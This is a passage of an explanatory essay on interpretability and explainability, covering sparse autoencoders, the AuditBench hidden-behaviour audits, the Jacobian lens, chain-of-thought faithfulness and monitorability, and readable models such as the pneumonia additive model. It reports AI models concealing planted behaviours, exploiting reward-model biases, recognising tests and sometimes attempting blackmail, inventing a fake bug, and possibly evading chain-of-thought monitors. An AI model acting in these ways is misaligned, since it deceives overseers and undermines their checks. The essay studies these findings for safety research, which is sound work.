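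A good score on these tests doesn't necessarily mean that an SAE has found the model's concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which either the encoder or the decoder kept its random starting weights. This resembles the randomisation check for saliency maps. Classifiers based on five features scored only 3–8% worse with the partly random SAEs than with fully trained ones. A version whose decoder could move only slightly from its random start rebuilt the model's activity about as well as a fully trained SAE, and sometimes better.

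This can happen because an SAE with enough patterns to choose from can rebuild almost any activity, whether or not the model uses those patterns. Similarly, a painter with thousands of randomly mixed colours can find one close to any shade in a painting, even if the original artist never used those colours.

SAEs also need to be compared with methods that do not use them. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAE-based classifiers on many datasets. They sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods did not consistently improve the results. SAEs also seemed good at finding false cues and mislabelled data, but the researchers then got similar results with simpler tools.

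*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising early results repeatedly misled the same team. Each time, the SAEs' advantage disappeared when the team looked hard for a strong alternative. The team had wanted SAEs to do better, which makes their account more persuasive. Their experience is also a reason to be cautious about any paper that reports an improvement over a weak baseline, especially one by researchers who have spent years developing the method.

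### Finding a fault that somebody has hidden

In 2025 Anthropic ran a test closer to Amodei's goal. A red team gave a model a hidden fault, and several blue teams had to work out what it was. The model had learned that the system that scored its answers had biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. It shaped its answers to fit these biases without telling the user.

Amodei reports that several blue teams succeeded and that some of them made good use of interpretability tools. The tools can therefore contribute to an investigation, but the teams may not have needed them, since a team might also have noticed the chocolate by asking for enough recipes. One fault in one model is also too little evidence to compare methods.

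Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), who include several Anthropic researchers, built a much larger test in *AuditBench*. They taught language models 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. Each model learned one behaviour, either from sample conversations that demonstrated it or from 40,000 fictional documents that described it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. They made one model for each combination, 56 in total.

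An AI agent investigated each model. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end of each investigation, the agent made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

| Extra tool | Share of investigations that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
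| A second AI writes many varied openings of texts for the suspect to continue | 58.0% |
| The suspect writes what a user might say next, in many varied conversations | 53.2% |
| The suspect completes answers whose first words a second AI has written | 51.6% |
| The suspect answers while the tool amplifies a pattern for honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model. Five tools that do look inside helped with some of the easier models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on those that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker secrecy training. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provided little benefit for any type of model.

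Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents sometimes wasted a tool's useful evidence because they hardly used the tool, could not separate the evidence from the noise, or failed to draw a conclusion from it. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, so an expert or a stronger model might get more out of an SAE. But this weakness matters in practice because a company that wants to check every new model before release will probably have to automate much of the work.

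Investigations with the best tool still missed the hidden behaviour 42% of the time, even with ten guesses. The researchers had also planted all of these behaviours. Faults that develop by accident during training could be easier to find, because nobody has trained the model to conceal them, or harder, because it may not be possible to describe them in a sentence that an investigator could guess.

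### Words the model has not said

The July 2026 paper introduced a method that is easier to use than an SAE because its output is a list of words. The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, estimates which words a model's current activity makes it more likely to say, either immediately or later. For each layer $\ell$, it calculates

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

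Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the model's activity at layer $\ell$ while it processes word $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is its activity at the last layer, at the same word or a later one. The derivative shows how a small change in $h_{\ell,t}$ would alter $h_{\text{final},t'}$. The researchers average it over a thousand texts to capture the activity's usual effect rather than its effect in one sentence. The last layer determines which word comes next, so multiplying the current activity at layer $\ell$ by $J_\ell$ gives an approximate score for every word the model knows.

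The spider example came from this method. In a larger test, the researchers used 50 questions that required an unspoken intermediate step and replaced the pattern for that step with another of the same kind. The answer changed to match in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They also showed that replacing the intermediate step took effect at earlier layers than replacing the answer directly. This makes it less likely that the "spider" pattern simply contained some of the answer "8".

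The paper claims that these patterns work like a *global workspace*, a term from the neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. The evidence is that the model can use one pattern for many purposes. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But over a wider range of such questions, replacements worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They were much more reliable for countries than for numbers.

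The researchers take no position on whether language models have experiences. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes the views of Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the global workspace theory of the brain. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and likewise concludes that the work does not settle the question. The answer hardly matters for explainability, because the lens can be useful either way.

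More important for explainability, the patterns the lens finds account for no more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity at any moment. The researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model switched from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so it clearly had another way to keep track of the language that the replacement had not affected.

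### Catching hidden objectives with the lens

The researchers tried the J-lens on the model from Anthropic's 2025 auditing experiment. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words even when the user asked for something unrelated, such as 17 times 23. They never appeared there for a comparison model without the hidden objective. The researchers also tried the *logit lens*, an older and simpler method that reads a layer's activity as though it were the last layer's. It found neither word.

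This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew what the model was hiding and could count the relevant words. An auditor who didn't know would have seen "reward" and "bias" alongside ordinary words such as "assistant" and "chat", and would have had to recognise which mattered. A test in which auditors used the lens on the 56 models of AuditBench without knowing the answers would be more convincing.

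Another experiment showed why it can be useful to look inside a model that behaves well. The researchers placed Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional company where it learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. But in 71% of them it wrote that the situation looked like a test, and the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything.

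The researchers then suppressed the patterns for these and similar words. The model recognised the test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, or 7%. An ordinary safety test would have recorded a perfect result, partly because the model suspected that the scenario was not real. With the patterns suppressed, it still refused on ethical grounds in the great majority of runs.

The paper does not claim that reading these words is enough to make a model safe. Many concepts have no single-word name, and some of the lens's lists make no sense. The Spanish passage suggests a more serious problem. If a model can write in Spanish without using the patterns the lens detects, it might also carry out a bad habit without using them, once it has practised the habit often enough.

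### Is the model's own reasoning an explanation?

Many recent language models write out a *chain of thought*, text in which they work through a problem before answering. This text is appealing as an explanation because anyone can read it without a probe or an SAE. But models learned to write it because it led to better answers, and that training doesn't guarantee that the text accurately describes how they reached those answers.

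Researchers can use hints to test whether a model's chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it includes the real reasons for the model's answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, and the model answers A. They then ask again, adding a hint that the answer is C, such as a remark that a professor thinks so. If the model now answers C, the hint almost certainly caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. If the chain of thought gives other reasons for C and doesn't mention the hint, it has left out the real reason.

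Researchers at Anthropic ran this test in 2025 with several kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and in that of DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time.

The test may understate how faithfully chains of thought record a model's reasoning on harder tasks. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it may be unable to solve a long problem that way. The global workspace paper supports this distinction. Suppressing the patterns found by the lens harmed the model's performance on school mathematics problems much less when it could write out its working than when it had to answer directly. The model seems to have done in writing some of the work it would otherwise have done internally. A chain of thought can therefore record a long calculation fairly well even if it is a poor guide to why a model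 changed its answer.

For safety, a company mainly needs *monitorability*, which means that someone who reads the chain of thought can tell when the model is misbehaving. The text may not need to be completely faithful for this. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and elsewhere called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. OpenAI has said that such monitoring helped its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour.

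A year later, monitoring had become harder. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Shorter outputs give a monitor less to read, but they can't fully explain the decrease, because OpenAI found that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths.

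Forkast, a news site, links the change to *recurrent depth*, a design that lets a model repeat some of its internal processing before it writes the next word, so more of the reasoning can happen without appearing in text. If this is the cause, better writing habits alone will not solve the problem, and researchers will depend more on methods that read the model's internals.

Forkast also reports that the "controllability" of the chain of thought rose from 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% in Astra. It describes this as an improvement, but that depends on who is in control. If the measure shows how well a model can change its chain of thought when asked, a higher score also means that the model can more easily change the text for other reasons. Models may be able to evade monitoring in this way, so a chain of thought with no signs of misbehaviour is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it used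 to be.

### Should researchers aim to understand the whole model?

Amodei bases his case for ambitious interpretability research on the problem of deception. He writes that asking a model whether it is deceptive is a bit like asking someone whether he is a terrorist. The answer may be informative, but nobody should rely on it. Evidence from inside the model would be harder to fake, and the blackmail experiment shows that a model's behaviour in a test can give too favourable an impression.

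Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that the field had chosen the wrong approach. They said years of work on individual neurons and circuits had produced little of practical value, and they doubted that anyone could compress the workings of a huge network into an account short enough for a person to understand. They thought AI researchers should start with the large-scale patterns that govern a model's behaviour, much as meteorologists predict storms without following every molecule of air.

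The compression argument is a strong reason to doubt that researchers can understand everything a model does. It is a weaker objection to more limited aims, because an explanation can leave out nearly all of a network and still answer a specific question. For example, finding a model's internal representation of a spider is enough to explain why it answered "8". But an auditor looking for deception does not know which question to ask, and a method that leaves out 90% of the model's activity may leave out the part that would reveal any deception.

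Smith and colleagues take a position between the two. They doubt that SAEs will ever recover a model's "true concepts", or even that such concepts exist. But they think an imperfect understanding can still help researchers find out whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims. Their team turned to more specific problems, such as comparing two versions of a model and studying models that researchers have deliberately made deceptive. They still recommend SAEs for exploring a puzzling failure when researchers don't know what to look for and so can't use a probe.

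This seems the most sensible response to the evidence so far. It sets a test that methods can fail, since one that cannot beat a simpler method on a practical task should lose its funding or priority. It could also lead researchers to abandon a good idea too early. A method may do worse than a simpler one for years before it becomes useful, and Smith and colleagues admit that it is very hard to tell a fixable flaw from a fundamental one.

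The results on the hardest models in AuditBench do not clearly favour either side. Chat-based tools found more hidden behaviours than tools that read the model's internals, which supports the critics, but this advantage largely disappeared on models trained on conversations and given the stronger secrecy training. If future models are better at concealment, today's best black-box methods may also fail, and Amodei's reason for wanting to look inside will become stronger even if the tools for that are not ready.

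### Have these methods affected a release?

In two examples from 2026, companies studied a model's reasoning around the time of its release. The first is in the global workspace paper, which applies the J-lens to conversations from Anthropic's pre-release safety audit of Opus 4.6. In one conversation, the model had failed to find a bug in some software and decided to invent one. The lens showed "panic" when the model changed its plan and "fake" as it began to add the bug, before its text had mentioned any deception. These readings help explain what happened, but the example doesn't show whether Anthropic had them when it decided to release the model, or whether they would have changed that decision.

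The second is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as the company's most capable widely available model and the first to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability on OpenAI's own scale. At this level, a model can find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A company would especially want to follow the reasoning of such a model. OpenAI released Astra despite the fall in monitorability but promised additional monitoring of its chain of thought, so the finding may have influenced the safeguards.

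## Why is it hard to explain an opaque model?

An explanation short enough to read has to leave out most of what a large model computes, and different methods leave out different things. Researchers have also proved that some popular methods cannot reliably predict what would happen if an input changed, although people often use them for this. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people should use models they can read directly for important decisions. The evidence supports her for many kinds of tabular data, but not yet for language.

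### When explanations conflict

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at three American companies. Twenty-two of the data scientists almost always ran more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. Nearly all of them accepted that different methods produce different numbers, but they objected when the methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing the same loan in another.

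The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on several kinds of data:

- **Tables.** They trained a neural network to predict defendants' COMPAS risk scores from seven features. For 14 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the two rankings of the features were negatively correlated for at least some defendants.
- **Text.** For a network that sorted news by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words.
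- **Images.** LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both scored the same large regions of a picture, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture, scored individual pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

Some of these conflicts arise because the methods measure different things. In the tables, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed strongly with a method that multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a feature, while the gradient times the feature's value measures how much the feature contributed in one case. In a linear model, the first is the feature's coefficient and the second is the coefficient times the feature's value. Both numbers can be right, but software may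 present either one as the feature's "importance".

Practitioners rarely have a good way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people five pairs of explanations selected because they conflicted. When participants saw a conflict, they chose SHAP 67% of the time it was offered and the gradient-times-value method only 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recently it had appeared. Another third were that an explanation matched their intuition, which is a poor guide when a model has learned something unexpected.

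The paper also reports that, of the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements in their own work, 12 (86%) relied on ad hoc rules or did not know how to resolve them. This is good evidence that the problem exists, but weak evidence of how common it is.

When explanation methods disagree, one option is to choose the explanation that scores best on a computed measure of faithfulness. But according to *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, there are so many measures that users are still unsure how to proceed. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree about it, with the developer choosing how much agreement to require. This would spare users the conflict, but two methods that agree can both be misleading.

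### One credit, two opposite models

SHAP and integrated gradients assign each feature a credit, and the credits add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline, a property called *completeness*. Both methods are also *linear*, meaning that if a model adds up a separate curve for each feature, a feature's credit depends only on its own curve. Developers often cite such properties as reasons to trust these methods. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that any method with both properties can fail to show how the model would respond to a change.

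The difficulty appears even in a model with one feature. Three hypothetical models score loan applicants by income alone, and a higher score makes approval more likely. The applicant earns £30,000, and the baseline income is £20,000.

| | Score at £20,000 | Score at £25,000 | Score at £30,000 | Score at £35,000 | Credit to income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
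| Model B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | +0.20 |
| Model C | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.10 |

With only one feature, completeness requires income's credit to equal the score at £30,000 minus the score at £20,000. Income therefore gets the same credit in models A and B, although earning £5,000 more would help the applicant under A and hurt her under B. Models A and C behave identically between £25,000 and £35,000, but income's credit has opposite signs in the two. With several features, linearity lets us build such examples for any one of them.

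The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary around the applicant's value, and some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes she cares about. Here the baseline is £20,000 and the range is £25,000 to £35,000. Second, the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

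Now suppose someone invents a rule for telling rising models from falling ones by looking only at the credit. Call the rule's lowest success rate on any rising model its specificity, and its lowest success rate on any falling model its sensitivity. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no rule can guarantee better results than a coin.

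This is a worst-case result, and a lender is unlikely to use a model that penalises higher incomes as model B does. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested networks trained on eight standard datasets. They checked whether the credits could be used to tell which way to change a feature to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

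These tests treated a positive credit as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. A Shapley value does not imply this, but people do read the credits in similar ways. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

The theorem does not apply to every task. If the model is linear, the credits show how it responds to changes. For very small changes, the gradient gives the answer. For larger changes, the user can run the model on altered inputs and see how the output changes. If each random alteration has a probability $p$ of revealing an effect, $n$ runs will reveal it with probability $1 - (1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.1$, for example, 22 runs are enough for a 90% chance.

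This is a reason to let a bank's complaints staff rerun its model instead of reading SHAP values. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that checking whether ten pixels of a watermark affect a fairly smooth model could take about 20,000 runs.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a separate impossibility result for much simpler functions, where a single group of correlated features is enough to make attribution fail. It proposes crediting groups of features instead of individual ones. In the invented loan model from the discussion of Shapley values, income and missed payments would then share one credit of 0.50. That avoids an arbitrary split, but the applicant would no longer learn which of the two to work on.

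### "Explain" can mean several things

Completeness has some use. If the applicant asks why she scored 0.50 when someone on £20,000 would score 0.30, "income accounts for the extra 0.20" is a correct answer under both model A and model B, but it doesn't tell her what to do next. A method can therefore suit a bank that has to account for a score without helping a customer who wants to improve hers.

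Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that researchers should define the task first and then look for a method that solves it directly. This is sensible when researchers have a definite question, but a hospital deciding whether a model is safe may not have one, because the danger could be a pattern nobody has thought to ask about.

### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, American researchers tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. On one dataset, neural networks reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple linear method. But the team decided the networks were too risky to use on patients.

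*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a readable system that learned from the data a rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used the pattern to send them home would have put them in danger.

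The team inferred that the networks had learned the same rule, but did not show it. They knew how to fix the asthma problem, but were more worried about similar patterns they did not know about. For example, if pregnant women had also received intensive treatment, the networks might recommend sending them home. Testing the networks on more patients from the same hospitals would not have helped, because those patients would have received the same care, so the rule would have looked accurate.

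Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used data on 14,199 patients from that project to train an *additive model*:

$$g(\text{risk}) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots$$

Each function $f_j$ is a curve that gives points for one feature, such as age, and $g$ converts between a probability and a point total. One extra point raises a typical 10% risk of death to about 23%. A doctor can look at the curve for age and see exactly how the model uses it. The model also includes ten pairs of features, and a chart can show each pair's combined effect.

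Their model found the asthma pattern again. It also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as signs of lower risk, patterns the original project had not noticed. Patients with those conditions may also have received earlier or more intensive care. An expert can correct such a pattern by deleting or redrawing its curve, without retraining the model.

Whether the pattern needs correcting depends on what the model is used for. In slides from a later talk, Caruana (2022) describes the original model as correct for a health insurer, which wants to predict deaths given the care patients actually receive. The model has to be repaired before doctors use it to decide on treatment.

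### Rudin's alternative

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause serious harm. A post hoc explanation that is simpler than the model must be wrong about it somewhere, and the user cannot tell where. A readable model avoids this problem because the calculation itself is the explanation.

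*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) points out that the field developed mainly for low-stakes uses, such as recognising handwriting and placing advertisements, where an occasional error matters little. It expresses doubt that a black box is ever necessary for decisions that can seriously harm people, and objects that most developers do not even try to build a readable model.

Besides additive models, they could try a *sparse scoring system*, which gives whole-number points for a few facts. A made-up system might give a patient two points for low blood pressure and one for being over 75, with a total of three meaning a 12% risk. A doctor can add up the points in her head. Designing a good system is harder, because ten possible facts, each worth any whole number of points from −5 to 5, allow about 26 billion systems. Software has to search for an accurate one, and rounding the numbers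 in an ordinary model may not produce it.

### Does readability cost accuracy?

DARPA assumed in 2016 that more understandable models tend to be less accurate. The table compares readable models with the best opaque model tested in the same study. The first two rows come from Caruana and colleagues. The last two come from Krishna and colleagues, who trained their models to study explanations, not to compare accuracy.

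| Prediction | Measure | Readable model | Best opaque model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia | AUROC | 0.858 | 0.849 |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | AUROC | 0.783 | 0.784 |
| COMPAS risk score | Accuracy | 84% | 84% |
| Loan default | Accuracy | 74% | 75% |

These differences are tiny. The loan models were tested on 200 applicants, so chance could easily produce a gap of several points. The first row leaves out the 1990s neural networks, but they beat logistic regression by only about 0.02 on this dataset, which would put them roughly level with the additive model.

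Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains such results with an idea named by the statistician Leo Breiman. Many datasets allow a large number of different models that are almost equally accurate. Researchers call this group the *Rashomon set*, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If $L(f)$ is the error of model $f$ and $f^*$ is the best model available, the set contains every model for which

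$$L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon$$

for some small tolerance $\varepsilon$.

Noise in the data makes the set of good models larger. Two loan applicants with identical records may behave differently, so no model can predict both correctly. If the best models are right about 70% of the time, their accuracy measured on 1,000 applicants has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, which is too large to tell many models apart. Complex models also tend to fit the noise, which pushes developers towards simpler ones. If simple models can closely imitate complex ones, a large enough set of good models is likely to contain a simple one.

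Sources differ on how far the proof extends. Scallan (2026), in *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, quotes Rudin as saying that it holds "under very general conditions" when data are noisy. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) makes a narrower claim. It describes proofs that noise produces many good models in specific cases, and a correlation between having many good models and having a simple, accurate one. Developers with noisy data therefore have good reason to look for a simple model, though they may not find one.

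How well a decision tree predicts also depends on the method used to search for it. Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. Rudin replies that Breiman was judging CART, his own method from 1984, which builds a tree using rules of thumb. Newer software can find much better small trees within minutes.

Rudin's work on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York suggests another benefit of readable models. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, but power engineers could read the simpler models and point out problems in the data. According to Rudin, accuracy then rose well above what the black boxes had achieved. Better data might have improved the black boxes too, so this is evidence that readable models help people find mistakes, but not that simpler models predict better.

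The Rashomon set also creates a difficulty for readable models. Suppose two measurements of a patient are almost identical, and one accurate model uses the first while another uses the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change when one model replaces the other, and a stable ranking has to be wrong about at least one of them. The only way to avoid both problems is to leave the two features unranked. A patient could therefore get different explanations from two equally accurate readable models, even though each explanation is exact. Rudin suggests studying the whole set to see which features matter in every good model and which matter only in some.

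### Images and language

Rudin's theory supports using simple models for noisy problems, such as predicting who will repay a loan, but not necessarily for problems in which the input determines the answer, such as recognizing a chair in a photograph. Very complex neural networks dominate image recognition and language, and her argument about noise is no reason to expect that a points score could replace them.

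For images, a *concept bottleneck model* is a compromise. To identify a bird, for example, a network first estimates concepts that people have chosen, such as "black wings" or "hooked beak", and a simple final step names the species using only those estimates. If the network has misjudged the beak, a person can correct that estimate and see whether the answer changes. When Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced these models in 2020, their best version was about two percentage points less accurate than an ordinary network at recognising bird species.

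Only the final step is readable, however. The part that decides whether the beak is hooked is still an opaque network, and its estimate can carry information about the species that has nothing to do with beaks. People also have to label the concepts in thousands of pictures. Some newer bottlenecks avoid this labeling by using a sparse autoencoder to find concepts in a trained network's activity and a language model to name them. These concepts are closer to what the network uses, but the names are the language model's guesses.

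Researchers have also tried to make language models easier to understand from the start. In November 2025, a team at OpenAI described small models trained with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each neuron connected to only a few others. The team could trace compact circuits for simple tasks, such as choosing the right kind of quotation mark to close quoted text in a computer program. But the models needed far more computation than ordinary ones of the same ability.

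In February 2026, the start-up Guide Labs released a larger model, Steerling-8B, which has eight billion parameters and passes most of its internal activity through a layer of concepts before it produces each word. The company is led by Julius Adebayo, who had earlier tested saliency maps. It claimed that the model had about 90% of the capability of existing models. Even if that is accurate, Steerling-8B is far less capable than the best systems of 2026. Its concept layer can also show which concepts contributed to a word without showing why they became active.

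### Readable models can mislead too

A doctor who can read a model's curve may still misinterpret it. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, yet the model's curve still ran through that range. The curve for age also fell after 100, probably because so few patients were that old. Caruana and colleagues noticed these oddities because the model was readable and because they knew enough about the data to be suspicious.

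A model's size can also make it hard to check. An expert could check all 56 curves and charts in the pneumonia model, but the model for hospital readmissions had 4,456. Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting them by how much each contributes to a patient's risk, so that a doctor can start with the most important. That works well for understanding one prediction, but a dangerous pattern that affects only a few patients could remain far down the list.

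Correcting a pattern in an opaque model may also be harder than deleting a curve from an interpretable one. If a developer removed asthma from the pneumonia data and retrained the model, it could still partly reproduce the error by linking wheezing, another feature in the data, to lower risk. Test accuracy would not reveal the error, because the test patients had also received intensive care.

Readable models can make people less alert to a model's mistakes. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked online participants to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. People who could see a simple model's formula predicted its outputs better than people who could not, but were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overwhelmed these participants. A hospital that adopts an additive model should therefore have experts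 check its curves before anyone uses it, rather than rely on a busy doctor to spot the asthma rule while treating a patient.
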